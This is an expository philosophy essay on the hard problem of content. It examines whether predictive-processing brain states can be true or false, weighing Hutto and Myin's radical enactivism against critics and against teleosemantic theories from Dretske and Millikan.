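# The hard problem of content and representational predictive processing

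## Mental content and the predictive account of the brain

The hard problem of content is the problem of explaining how a physical state, such as a pattern of brain activity, could be true or false of anything. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin named it in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). For example, a dog watches its owner hide a treat under the left of two cups. The owner blocks the dog's view, moves the treat to the right cup and lets the dog go, and the dog runs to the left cup. Many philosophers and psychologists would say that the dog falsely believed the treat was on the left. Hutto and Myin would say that the dog's behaviour failed, because its earlier dealings with the cups led it to a cup with no food, but that nothing inside the dog was false. The same disagreement arises over predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and reducing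 the error of those predictions. Its proponents describe the brain as having models and hypotheses, which are things that can be wrong.

Dogs do behave this way. *Citizen Science as a New Tool in Dog Cognition Research* (Stewart, MacLean and colleagues, 2015) reports results from 522 pet dogs whose owners gave them a series of tests at home, including this switch between two cups. Over four trials the dogs picked the cup that held the food about 26 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though they might have smelled the treat. This is good evidence that the dogs relied on memory. It does not settle whether the memory was a belief, because a false belief and a mere trace of the earlier event would both send the dog to the left cup. Choosing between the two descriptions requires deciding what would make a memory capable of being false.

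### Content, correctness conditions and vehicles

In *A twofold tale of one mind*, Myin and van den Herik (2020) adopt a definition of content that many philosophers share: a state has content if it specifies something in a way that can be assessed for truth or accuracy. Their model case is the sentence "Snow is white", which specifies a colour for snow and would be false if snow were green. The conditions under which a contentful state is true or accurate are its correctness conditions. If a dog believes that a treat is under the left cup, the belief's correctness condition is that the treat is there, and the belief is false if the owner has moved it. A state with no correctness conditions has no content in the disputed sense, even if it is useful.

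The vehicle of a content is whatever carries it. A printed sentence's vehicle is ink on paper, and a brain's would be something like a pattern of neural activity. *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing* (Facchin 2021) follows the custom of modelling mental representations on public ones such as maps, so that a representation involves a vehicle, a target and a system that uses the vehicle. With a street map, these are the sheet of paper, the city and the person using the map to walk through it. The distinction between vehicle and content matters because evidence for a vehicle is easy to mistake for evidence of content. Suppose a dog watches a treat go under the left-hand cup and then goes left. People who attribute content to the dog's brain and people who don't can agree that seeing the treat hidden changed something in its brain, and that this change sent it left, but they disagree about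 whether the change had correctness conditions.

Content also differs from directedness, which philosophers call intentionality. The dog's search, for example, is directed at the treat. Most philosophers have treated intentionality and representation as the same thing, as *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* (2018) points out, but Hutto and Myin separate them in *Evolving Enactivism*. They use the term "Ur-intentionality" for having a target without specifying it in any way that could be true or accurate. They allow that a creature with Ur-intentionality may have experiences, so that the cup looks or smells a certain way to the dog, but they deny that such experience describes the cup.

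Content also differs from information, at least in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. The number of rings in a trunk covaries with the tree's age, so a forester can use the rings to estimate it. Some trees add no ring in a bad year, which makes the forester's estimate too low. The mistake is the forester's, because the trunk made no estimate. Myin and van den Herik make the same distinction with wet soil and a weather report. Wet soil in a town is specific to rain there, in that the rain produced it, but only the report specifies that it is raining and can therefore be false.

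Brains are less like tree trunks than this comparison suggests, as the neuroscientist Eric Thomson argued in an exchange with Hutto and Myin. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. It sings badly at first, then corrects itself until its song matches the one it heard. Birds that lose their hearing never achieve this match. Thomson argues that the bird must store a template of the song and compare its own efforts with it, so the template has content and the bird can be wrong. He concedes that covariance alone is not enough for representation, since a tree's shadow would then represent the time of day, so he also requires that the stored pattern have the function of guiding behaviour. Myin replied that learning has changed the bird's brain so that it corresponds to the song, that this correspondence explains the later singing, and that calling it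 stored information adds nothing to the explanation. The songbird is still a harder case for Myin than tree rings are, because a tree never corrects its rings against anything.

### What explanatory naturalism asks for

Explanatory naturalism requires us to explain content by facts the natural sciences accept, without assuming content at the start. Suppose someone explains a dog's false belief that a treat is on the left by saying that cells in its brain encode the message that the treat is on the left. A message already has content, so this explanation moves the problem from the dog to its cells. According to Hutto and Myin, a theory of content has to account for states that represent the world as being a certain way and that are, in good cases, true or accurate. A naturalist may build that account only from scientifically respectable natural phenomena.

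Naturalistic accounts of content usually draw on covariance, structural resemblance (a match between the relations among one set of items and the relations among another) and biological function. Hutto and Myin argue that covariance and resemblance are common in nature and have no built-in standard of correctness, and that function supplies the wrong kind of standard. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* ranks the difficulty of explaining content in natural terms second only to consciousness among the obstacles to a naturalistic view of the mind. Those who deny that a dog has beliefs also need to explain content. Hutto and Myin accept that people make true and false statements, so they need to explain how creatures without content came to do so.

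### Predictive processing step by step

On an older account of vision, the brain builds what we see from the bottom up, detecting first edges, then shapes, then whole objects such as a teacup. In predictive processing, much of the information flows the other way, from the top down. Suppose a cat is sitting on a desk. Light from the cat reaches the retina and produces a signal in the nervous system. The cat is the hidden cause of that signal, because the nervous system has access only to the signal and not to the cat itself. As Wiese and Metzinger (2017) explain in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, inferring the cause from the effect is hard because different causes can have the same effect. A cushion in poor light might produce much the same pattern on the retina.

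Predicting a sensory signal from its cause is easier than inferring the cause from the signal. If we know that a cat is present, and know the light and the distance, we can work out roughly what signal should arrive. According to predictive processing, the brain contains a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensory input. It also has a recognition density, which is its current probability distribution over the possible causes, with perhaps a large share for a cat and a small one for a cushion. The brain uses both to predict the incoming signal, and the difference between the prediction and the signal is the prediction error. It then uses the error to revise the recognition density. If the shape turns out to have square corners, the cat becomes less probable and the cushion more probable. The brain keeps predicting and revising until little error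 remains.

An ideal reasoner would revise its expectations by Bayes' rule, which fixes how much a given piece of evidence should change them. The exact calculation is often too difficult to carry out, but predictive processing theorists claim that reducing prediction error approximates it in the long run. They use KL-divergence to measure how far the recognition density, the brain's approximate answer, is from the ideal one. Theorists disagree about whether a large divergence means that the brain misrepresents the world.

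This process runs at many levels at once. Higher levels deal with large, slowly changing features, such as which object is present, and lower levels with fine detail such as texture. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, which is how context can alter what we see. Clark (2015), in *Radical Predictive Processing*, gives the example of an ambiguous character that people read as 13 after a 12 and as B after an A, because the higher-level prediction differs. The brain also weights errors by how reliable it estimates them to be, a weighting that theorists call precision. In fog, an error in the visual signal should count for less than on a clear day.

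The same process of error correction can also produce the generative model. Clark describes a network that Rao and Ballard built in 1999, which started with random connection weights and received thousands of small patches cut from photographs of natural scenes. Each level predicted the level below, and the errors were used to adjust the weights. Without any labelled examples of edges, the first level came to respond to edges and bars at particular angles, and the second to larger combinations of them. Naturalists have reason to like this result, since error correction alone produced a structure suited to the scenes. It is a further question whether this gives the structure any content about the scenes.

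The brain can reduce error either by revising the recognition density or by acting. In an example from Clark's *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, a man predicts that he is seeing his cat, but the signal does not match. He may switch to predicting that he is seeing his computer screen, or he may turn his head until the cat comes into view, making the original prediction true. On this theory, ordinary bodily movement works in the same way. The brain predicts the sensations that an arm would send back if it had already moved. Because the arm hasn't moved, there is an error, which reflexes in the spinal cord remove by moving the arm. The neuroscientist Karl Friston calls this active inference.

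The dog's behaviour is easy to describe in these terms. Its generative model and recent input give most of the probability to a treat on the left. Predictions of running and sniffing bring about those actions, the empty cup produces a large error, and the recognition density shifts to the right-hand cup. The prediction, mismatch and correction seem to show that the dog had a false belief, but radical enactivists would deny this while accepting most of the mechanism.

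### Why the brain seems secluded

On this account, the brain has only its sensory input to work with. Wiese and Metzinger illustrate this with Daniel Dennett's thought experiment in which you are shut inside the control room of a giant robot and must steer it through a dangerous world using only the signals from its sensors. Gallagher and Allen (2016) report in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition* that Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who has done much to develop predictive processing, concludes that the mind is "inferentially secluded" from the world. He puts the boundary in the spinal cord, where predictions from the brain meet error signals from the muscles. Clark has similarly written that the world is "off-limits" to the brain. Seclusion gives theorists a strong motive to posit representations, because a system that cannot reach the world seems to need something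 inside that stands in for it.

The motive is weaker than it looks, because Dennett's pilot is a person who already knows what a robot is and can wonder whether there is a cliff ahead. The thought experiment illustrates what a mind that already has content would do with poor evidence, but it doesn't explain how anything in the control room came to have content. Seclusion is also optional. Wiese and Metzinger list it as a controversial feature of the framework, and as a claim about knowledge rather than computation. Gallagher and Allen defend a version they call predictive engagement, in which the brain is one part of a loop running through body and environment, and prediction is part of how the whole organism adjusts to its surroundings.

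Like the control room, the vocabulary makes it natural to think of brain states as having content. A hypothesis may be false, a model may be inaccurate, and the conclusion of an inference may not follow. Wiese and Metzinger write that the brain's statistical estimates "function as representations" of what is out there. They explain the process through a teacher who finds an insulting note on his desk, guesses which pupil wrote it, has that pupil write the same words, and compares the ink. If the ink differs, he moves on to another suspect. The teacher's hypothesis that this pupil wrote the note plainly has correctness conditions. Wiese and Metzinger caution that the brain differs from the teacher, who is a person acting deliberately and has a short list of suspects.

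In statistics, "model" and "inference" are names for mathematical objects and operations, and one can carry out the operations without deciding whether anything in them is about the world. Many philosophers of predictive processing hold that generative models represent by structural resemblance, as a map does. Facchin disagrees. He examined a simple neural network that controls several robots and concluded that no part of it carries content, although it lets the robots deal skilfully with their surroundings.

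### Clark's conservative and radical readings

Andy Clark, the philosopher most associated with combining predictive processing with work on the body and action, distinguishes two readings of the theory. On the conservative reading, the brain selects the hypothesis that best explains its input, and its generative model reproduces the structure of the outside world in some detail. An organism with such a model could, in Clark's phrase, "throw away the world" and use the inner copy to plan its actions. *Brain, Mind, World* attributes this reading to Hohwy.

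Clark favours the radical reading, on which predictions serve above all to control action and the models are as sparse as the task allows. His main example is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. Fielders seem to run so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed through their visual field, which brings them to the right spot without their having to calculate the ball's path or where it will land. Fielders who have to stand still and say where the ball will land do rather badly. In predictive terms, the brain assigns high precision to errors about the ball's apparent acceleration and very little to nearly everything else.

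Clark finds support for this reading in the theory itself. A good predictive model scores well on accuracy minus complexity, and complexity grows with the number of parameters, so a detailed inner copy scores worse when a simpler rule would do. He also cites an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They looked back at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, apparently remembering its colour or its position but not both. The finding is evidence against a rich inner copy of the scene but not against content, since remembering only that the next block is red would still be remembering something that could be false.

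Clark keeps representations. When asked how radical he wanted to be, he named and rejected a third position, "really radical" predictive processing, which gives up inner models and representations. He argues that the theory depends on a difference between predictions and error signals. An error requires a comparison, and the predictions come from a model tuned by past experience. He thinks that without the contents of the predictions, only looping influences with an unexplained asymmetry would remain. This is a good argument for comparison and for a learned source of predictions. But a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, and few people think the setting represents anything about the room. Clark therefore needs a further argument to show that the predictions have content.

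Clark's own description of the contents makes that argument harder to give. He expects them to be alien to ordinary language, mixing estimates of the world with estimates of uncertainty and recipes for action. He also quotes with approval Itay Shani's remark that sensory systems are not concerned with truth and accuracy as such, but with action and with keeping the organism stable. If content requires truth or accuracy conditions, Clark concedes a good deal here to those who deny that there is any content.

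### Enactivism and radical enactivism

Enactivism is a family of views on which cognition consists in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. In its classic statement, *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that organism and environment shape each other over a history of interaction, so that a creature brings forth the world it perceives instead of recovering one that already existed. Radical enactivism, which Hutto and Myin defend, adds that basic cognition, meaning cognition that does not depend on language or practices of truth-telling, has no content.

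In trying to reconcile predictive processing with enactivism, Clark can appeal to representations that are geared to action from the start. Varela and his co-authors objected to representations because they understood them as neutral mirrors of a ready-made world, which Clark's are not. Hutto and Myin's objection still applies, however. *Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account* (2021) reports that they reject action-oriented representations along with conservative ones, because a representation geared to action still needs correctness conditions, and the origin of those conditions still has to be explained.

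Radical enactivists deny that the dog is a simple stimulus-response machine. Myin and van den Herik describe basic remembering as partly re-living an earlier experience. An animal approaching a tree may re-live the moment when a dog burst out from behind it, without making any claim about when or where that happened. On their account, content arises when people take part in practices where they can ask whether a statement is true, correct one another and take back what they said. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but Myin and van den Herik hold that the only standard that applies to these calls is whether the monkeys escape being eaten. They allow that we can describe a monkey as mistaken when it gives the snake call at a garden hose, but they think this description plays no part in explaining what the monkey does.

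Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, a philosopher sympathetic to much of enactivism, objects that this divides people too deeply from other animals, whose calls she regards as meaningful and sometimes false. Myin and van den Herik answer that a call may be meaningful in an everyday sense and still lack content as they define it. Their answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on the claim that standards of truth require the ability to reflect on them. Someone who thinks a songbird already has a standard of accuracy when it corrects itself against a remembered song will not accept that claim without further argument, and will probably think the dog at the empty cup has such a standard too.

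## Hutto and Myin's argument that covariance is not content

Hutto and Myin deny that the dog at the empty cup had a false belief. One of their main reasons is that they think nobody has explained in natural terms how a state of its brain could be false. They argue for this in the fourth chapter of their 2013 book, mainly against the philosopher Fred Dretske, who tried to explain content in terms of information. According to *The given and the hard problem of content* (Salis, 2022), Dretske took information to be what we can learn from a signal, as distinct from how much we can learn. He thought we can learn truths about other states of affairs from signals reaching the senses. If so, an animal that takes in information has already taken in truths about its surroundings, and a theory of belief need only explain what the animal does with them.

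Hutto and Myin ask what information would have to be for this to work. On their definition, one state of affairs carries information about another if and only if the two covary lawfully, or reliably enough. A fingerprint on a glass therefore carries information about who held the glass, whether or not anyone ever looks at the print.

Hutto and Myin don't number the steps of their argument, and Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, complains that they never explicitly define the hard problem. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly as follows.

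1. A state has content only if it has correctness conditions.
2. The notion of information that the natural sciences license is covariance.
3. Covariance does not give a state correctness conditions.
4. Anyone who wants to explain content naturalistically may not assume content at the start.
5. So theories that explain content by information fail.

Hutto and Myin argue for this conclusion with a dilemma. Suppose a theorist claims that a brain state is about a cat because it carries information about a cat. If "information" means covariance, the theorist has not explained how the state could be false. If it means something richer that can already be true or false, the theorist has assumed what needed explaining. A theorist could still insist that contentful properties exist in nature even though covariance does not fully explain them. Tom Roberts, in his 2013 review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*,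 compares this option to David Chalmers's view that consciousness is natural but irreducible. Hutto and Myin do not rule this option out, but they see no good grounds for optimism about it, since it would probably have to wait for new physics or new metaphysics.

### Whether content needs correctness conditions

The first premise is the usual definition of content, which *Extensive enactivism* (Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin, 2014) takes from the philosopher Tim Crane. *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) adds that a contentful state takes things to be a way they might not be.

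Evan Thompson, co-author of *The Embodied Mind*, rejects this premise in his 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism*. He notes that philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience as we live through it, use "content" for the way a thing appears to someone, including its relevance given that person's skills and needs. A chair might stand out as a place to sit for a tired adult and as something to climb for a toddler. Thompson holds that such appearances are contents even though they represent nothing and have no correctness conditions in the usual sense. Hutto and Myin call this usage lax because most analytic philosophers assume that content entails correctness conditions.

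Thompson is right that majority opinion among analytic philosophers settles nothing. But his objection does little to defend Hutto and Myin's opponents. Dretske wanted states that can be wrong, and so does a predictive processing theorist who describes the brain's hypotheses as inaccurate. Thompson denies that basic cognition relies on inner representations, so he could accept everything the argument implies about such representations and still use "content" in his own way.

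### Whether science has any other notion of information

Hutto and Myin rely on the philosopher Pierre Jacob for the claim that science licenses only covariance. Jacob observed that many sciences use "information" in the sense in which footprints carry information about feet. Eric Thomson, who raised the case of the songbird, objects in a comment on Hutto and Myin's account of the brain that information is no metaphor, because sensory physiologists measure it all the time. He is right, but he describes what they measure as the covariance or predictability between two sets of variables, which fits Hutto and Myin's premise well.

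The usual measure is mutual information, which tells us how much our uncertainty about one variable falls when we learn the value of another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. Suppose that a cat is in view half the time, and that a certain cell fires on 90 per cent of the occasions when there is a cat and 10 per cent of the occasions when there isn't. The mutual information is about 0.53 bits, on a scale where 1 bit would mean that the cell's activity settled the matter. Now suppose that a different cell fires on 10 per cent of the occasions with a cat and 90 per cent of those without. The mutual information is again 0.53 bits. Someone who knows only this figure can't tell whether firing goes with cats or with their absence, let alone whether the cell has got something wrong when it fires at a cushion.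 "False alarm" is a description that we add once we have decided to treat firing as a sign of cats.

Miłkowski mainly objects that covariance is not the only natural notion of information. He also points to structural similarity and the information by which a signal controls behaviour. He adds that most naturalistic theories of content, including those based on biological function, never relied on covariance alone. If he is right, Hutto and Myin's premise is too strong, and their argument applies only to theorists who rely on covariance alone. Whether these other resources explain content any better than covariance is a separate question.

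### Why covariance cannot be false

Critics of the book mostly accept that covariance is not content. Suppose again that the cell fires at a cushion in poor light. We could say that it wrongly signalled a cat, or that it covaries with cats only imperfectly, which Hutto and Myin's definition allows because it requires only that the covariance be reliable enough. Nothing about covariance favours the first description. In fact the cell covaries more closely with the presence of either a cat or a cat-shaped cushion in poor light, and on that reading it made no mistake. We can do the same with any supposed error by widening the condition to include the awkward case. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* quotes Hutto and Myin's conclusion that "if information is nothing but covariance then it is not any kind of content".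 They then restrict this claim to content defined at least partly in terms of truth.

Miłkowski supports the same premise with a formal argument. Covariance is symmetric, so if the number of rings in a trunk covaries with the tree's age, the age covaries with the number of rings. It is also reflexive, because everything covaries with itself. Representation need not have either property. A portrait of Napoleon represents Napoleon, but he doesn't represent the portrait, and the portrait doesn't represent itself. Miłkowski thinks this alone shows that representing is not covarying.

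The argument from falsity is stronger than the argument from symmetry. A defender of informational theories could avoid the symmetry argument by making the definition apply in only one direction. Smoke would then carry information about fire if smoke never occurred without fire, even if some fires produced no smoke. But smoke that never occurs without fire is never false about fire, so this change does not answer the argument from falsity.

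Mohan Matthen points out in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* that contentful states also stand in logical relations, which covariance does not supply. If Sally believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, we expect her to conclude that the match is off. But if we knew only that one state in Sally covaried with rain and another with the truth of the conditional, we would have no reason to expect the two to produce a third that had anything to do with the match.

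Roberts notices that Hutto and Myin don't discuss Jerry Fodor's theory, which adds a condition to covariance to make room for error. On Fodor's theory, cushions set off the cat state only because cats do, whereas cats would set it off even if cushions did not. This asymmetry marks the cushion cases as mistakes, and Fodor can state it without mentioning content. Roberts is right that more work is needed to show that the theory fails. One reason to doubt the theory is that the same asymmetry occurs where nobody would speak of mistakes. A hairpin opens a cheap lock only because the key does, and the key would open it even if hairpins didn't. Fodor's defenders would have to say how the cat state differs from the lock, and it is not obvious that they could do so in terms of covariance and dependence alone.

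### Whether a scientist may take content for granted

Hutto and Myin borrow their notion of naturalism from the philosopher Michael Wheeler's Muggle constraint, named after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. An explanation meets the constraint if it appeals only to wholly non-magical things. Salis remarks that this is rather liberal, since it excludes spooky things without saying which natural things a theorist may use. The argument depends mostly on a separate ban on assuming content at the start.

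Miłkowski agrees that nobody may presuppose content when explaining what makes content possible, but he denies that this binds scientists who use content to explain something else. Experimenters rely on measurements without first giving a theory of measurement, and a psychologist may likewise explain why a dog ran left by citing its false belief, without first giving a theory of belief. Miłkowski also argues that such a theory must be possible. The claim that nothing is ever true or false is self-defeating, so there are true and false statements, and a naturalist may assume that they can exist in nature.

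This is a fair account of how scientists divide up their work, but it does not give the psychologist everything she needs. Hutto and Myin accept that people make true and false statements, but deny that a dog's brain contains anything true or false. True sentences give us a reason to think that content has some natural explanation, but that explanation could well cover sentences and leave out dogs.

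### Matthen's objection to the inference

Matthen grants that content has semantic properties, such as truth and reference, and that covariance alone doesn't confer them. But he denies that content must therefore involve a kind of information "meatier" than covariance. He thinks a state that carries information only by covariance could still have content because of the system it belongs to. The system has to treat its states in ways that fit the logic of the information they carry, as Sally's mind does when it moves from her two beliefs to the third. He thinks perception works this way too. Some cells respond to circles, some to lines and some to ovals, and a brain region that specialises in faces becomes active only when these shapes are arranged as a face.

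This is a good objection because Hutto and Myin's premises concern what covariance does on its own, and a theory may use covariance within a larger structure. The difficulty is explaining how states of that larger structure could be false. An electrical socket with two round holes and a slot beneath may activate the face region. Every part of the system has then worked as its organisation dictates. Whether the system has made an error depends on whether the region's activity is about faces or face-like arrangements, and its organisation is compatible with both. Matthen believes that the relevant kind of information depends on biological function, but he considers this irrelevant to his dispute with Hutto and Myin. It seems more relevant than he allows, because without function his account does not yet explain what would make the socket case a mistake.

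### How much the argument proves

Hutto and Myin state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. According to the abstract of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, positing informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism, which one could easily read as permanently ruling out every natural theory of content. They describe the book's conclusion more modestly when introducing their second book. There they write that, given the current state of play, their opponents lack the naturalised theory of content they need and are unlikely to provide it.

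*Evolving Enactivism* also widens the problem. Nascimento's review of the book describes it as a problem for anyone who thinks that minds literally extract content from the environment and encode it, as if content were a commodity. The dilemma is now that the available notions of content, including structural resemblance and biological function as well as covariance, are either too weak to give representations their semantic properties or too strong for a naturalist to accept.

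Hutto and Myin claim that no naturalistic account of content can succeed with covariance, resemblance and function alone. They cannot consistently claim that every naturalistic account will fail, because they promise one themselves. Some critics accuse them of a double standard, arguing that the hard problem would also defeat their own account of language. Hutto and Myin answer that the problem is impossibly hard only for naturalists who use overly narrow resources. Their own "relaxed" naturalism draws on anthropology, developmental psychology, comparative psychology and social neuroscience.

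The premises establish only that covariance by itself is not content. No discovery about neurons could overturn this, because it depends on what covariance is. But the premises don't show that a theory that adds something to covariance must fail, so Hutto and Myin have to refute each such theory separately, which is why the omission of Fodor matters. The prediction that their opponents are unlikely to succeed can only be an induction from past failures.

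### Basic minds without content

Even if nobody could explain content in dogs, it would not follow that dogs have none, since many things existed before anyone could explain them. Hutto and Myin therefore also claim that we can fully explain what basic minds do without mentioning content. If content is both unexplained and unnecessary, they see no reason to posit it. Whether it is unnecessary depends on whether particular explanations, such as Myin's account of the songbird, succeed without it, and that has to be assessed case by case.

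Hutto and Myin offer Ur-intentionality in place of content. Evolution and learning have shaped creatures to respond to certain things, and on their account this history fixes what a creature targets. In the good cases, a creature succeeds because some of its states correspond to states of its environment. Hutto and Myin accept that norms apply here, since a response can fail to do what it evolved to do, but they deny that these are norms of truth or accuracy. They extend the account to bacteria, plants and much of what humans do.

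Ur-intentionality also keeps Hutto and Myin's account of language from being circular. Social practices require cognition. If all cognition is intentional, and all intentionality involves content, then people needed contentful minds before they could have social practices, so content cannot have come from those practices. Hutto and Myin deny that all intentionality involves content. On their account, people could at first imitate one another and attend to the same things without representing anything. Content came later, with public symbols and the practice of making claims. Salis notes that the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had reached a similar position in the 1950s. On Sellars's view, a parrot that reliably squawks "That's red" at red things has not made a claim, because it doesn't know what follows from something being red. Thompson regards Hutto and Myin's version as a proposal for an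 account, because they do not explain how the symbols and practices generate contents.

Mark Rowlands questions whether directedness without content makes sense. According to *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024), he objects that whatever mechanism relates a frog to a fly relates it in the same way to the fly's undetached parts, so we can't say what the frog is directed at until we say how the fly is presented to it. Hutto and Myin allow that things look and feel a certain way to a creature, but they also want their explanation to rest on the bare relation between creature and target, and they have not made clear how these fit together. The paper finds directedness without content promising but objects that Hutto and Myin explain its origin only by a general appeal to evolution. It suggests that the details lie in how animals learn to perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

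### What brains do instead

To explain what brains do if they don't process content, Hutto and Myin start with the philosopher Rosa Cao, who examined whether parts of the brain send each other contentful signals. She found that a single neuron could communicate very little to its neighbours. The receiving neuron has access to so little that the message would amount to something like "I'm active!" A neuron responds to local conditions and rewards, and evolution has coordinated these with conditions outside the animal, to which the neuron has no access. Hutto and Myin accept this conclusion about single neurons and extend it to all neural activity.

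Hutto and Myin call this extension the only twist, but it is a large one. Cao thinks that whole areas of the brain may use minimal content, and that the best example of something that uses meaningful information is the whole organism, because it is flexible and able to act. Hutto and Myin agree with her that we should look to the organism, but they deny that organisms without language have any content either. Her findings about neurons don't support that claim.

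Hutto and Myin also deny that brains process information, even in the sense of information that has no content. They draw on Christopher Timpson, who argues in his work on quantum teleportation that "information" is an abstract noun and does not name a substance that could travel from place to place. Thomson's point that physiologists measure information does not count against this, because meteorologists can measure how closely the rainfall in two towns agrees without supposing that anything passes between the towns. Hutto and Myin therefore prefer to say that brains are sensitive to information. The neural activity that lets an animal recognise its owner covaries with the owner because of their past dealings, and it influences what the animal does next without storing a description of the owner.

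Hutto and Myin argue that the distinction between covariance and content is more than a matter of labels, because it affects whether brains should be said to compute. They consider the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's view that information processing counts as computation only when it is independent of the medium, so that the same process could run in neurons or in silicon. Following Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, they suspect that theorists have mistaken the abstractness of their models for a feature of the brain. The distinction also affects the notion of a vehicle. Hutto and colleagues point out that without content there are no vehicles of content, so a pattern of activity in the dog's brain may help send the dog to the left-hand cup without being the vehicle of anything.

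## Whether biological function can supply content

Hutto and Myin's argument leaves room for theories that add something to covariance, and many philosophers add biological function. According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on the function of the state, or of the system that produces or uses it. Teleosemanticists can agree that covariance is not content. They think function supplies the standard of correctness that covariance lacks, because a thing can fail to perform its function.

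A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Most teleosemanticists define function historically, as what earlier things of the same kind did that led natural selection to favour them. A damaged part therefore keeps its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin even though damage prevents it from doing so. Functions can also lapse, as with an emu's wings, which are no longer for flying although they descend from wings that were. Many theorists add that learning can give a state a function within one animal's lifetime. Having a function means that a gland can malfunction, which smoke and tree rings cannot, but it does not mean that the gland ought to secrete melatonin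 in the way that people ought to keep promises.

### Dretske's theory

Dretske built his theory on indication, a strict form of covariance. A state indicates a fire only if there is a fire and, given the state and normal background conditions, the probability of a fire is one, so no state can indicate something untrue. In a 1986 passage that Miłkowski quotes, Dretske defined what he called functional meaning. If a thing d has the function of indicating the condition of another thing w, and performs it partly by indicating, through being G, that w is F, then d's being G means that w is F.

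Dretske applied this to a marine bacterium that needs oxygen-free water. Its tiny internal magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer the bacterium down, away from the surface. Here d is the magnets, G is their pointing in a certain direction, w is the water in that direction, and F is being free of oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium heads for water that will harm it. Its magnets no longer indicate oxygen-free water, because there is none where they point. But they still have the function of indicating it, so, as Feser (2010) explains, they still mean that oxygen-free water lies that way, which is now false.

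Dretske himself noted that the magnets' function may instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In that case, no error occurs when the bar magnet changes the field, because the bacterium's magnets follow the change perfectly. Both descriptions of the function fit the evolutionary history.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, traces the problem to a trade-off between allowing for error and giving a state one definite meaning. Suppose that a young bird learns to peck when a certain cell fires, and that the cell fires 100 times during learning, each time with a small dark moving speck in view. Of these specks, 95 are edible, 90 are flies and 85 are houseflies. If a state means only what it indicated perfectly during learning, the cell means "speck", and the bird made no errors while it was learning. That is hard to believe, since animals make mistakes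 throughout learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, errors become possible, but the cell correlates at 0.95 with food, 0.90 with flies and 0.85 with houseflies, and the theory does not determine which of these it means. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, had already concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory.

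Buckner proposes that a state's content is whatever the animal's later learning from prediction errors tends to make the state better at detecting. If the bird pecks at a speck of soot, finds that it doesn't taste as predicted, and gradually stops responding to soot, then the cell was about something like flies or food all along, and pecking at the soot was a mistake. The proposal suits predictive processing, and it fits flexible learners such as dogs better than animals whose responses hardly change. It narrows the possible contents but doesn't always leave only one, because a bird that gets better at detecting flies will usually get better at detecting food too.

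### Millikan's theory

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the system that uses a state. It requires a signal to pass between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to each other. Among vervet monkeys, the producer is the monkey that calls and the consumer is the one that hears it. A vervet that hears the leopard call runs up a tree, which helps it survive only if there is a leopard nearby. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* identifies the call's truth condition with the circumstance in which the hearer's response would be appropriate to its survival, so the leopard call is false when there is no leopard. Myin and van den Herik accept no standard for these calls beyond the monkeys' survival, but Millikan and Papineau hold that this standard is enough to give the calls truth conditions.

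The same steps apply inside a single animal. Suppose your visual system sends a signal that guides your hand to a cup. Your hand will grasp the cup in the normal way only if the cup is where the signal directs your hand, so the cup's being there is the signal's truth condition. If the cup is somewhere else, the signal is false, which explains why your hand closes on air.

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, argue that Hutto and Myin overlook how much Millikan's theory differs from one that simply adds a function to covariance. Dretske starts with an existing covariance and adds that something has the function of maintaining it. In Millikan's theory, the needs of the signal's consumer determine which correspondence matters, and the signal may covary rather badly with the relevant condition. Vervets could do well to climb in response to a leopard call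 that is false nine times out of ten, because a wasted climb takes little effort and a leopard may kill them. Signals can also be true by accident. If a fault in your visual system sends the cup signal and a cup happens to be there, the signal is true even though your visual system was not working properly.

### Whether the problem was solved long ago

Miłkowski subtitled his 2015 paper "Solved (Long Ago)" because he thinks theories like these had solved the hard problem decades before Hutto and Myin named it. If content were simply a relation between a vehicle and its target, a hallucination of a rat would have no content, because relations hold only between things that exist and there is no rat. Miłkowski says philosophers have known this at least since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. That is why the leading naturalists add something else, such as function. For Dretske, the activity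 in a hallucinating person's visual pathway has the function of indicating what is in view. It keeps that function even though there is no rat to indicate, so it has content, and that content is false.

Miłkowski concludes that Dretske solved the problem at least in principle, since nothing in Dretske's account is unnatural. He admits that Dretske's early notion of function was imprecise, that strict indication is too strong a requirement, and that Dretske failed to link content with agency. He thinks others have done better at linking the two. In Mark Bickhard's theory, for instance, basic representations prepare an animal for possible actions and implicitly have the content that a certain action would succeed in certain circumstances.

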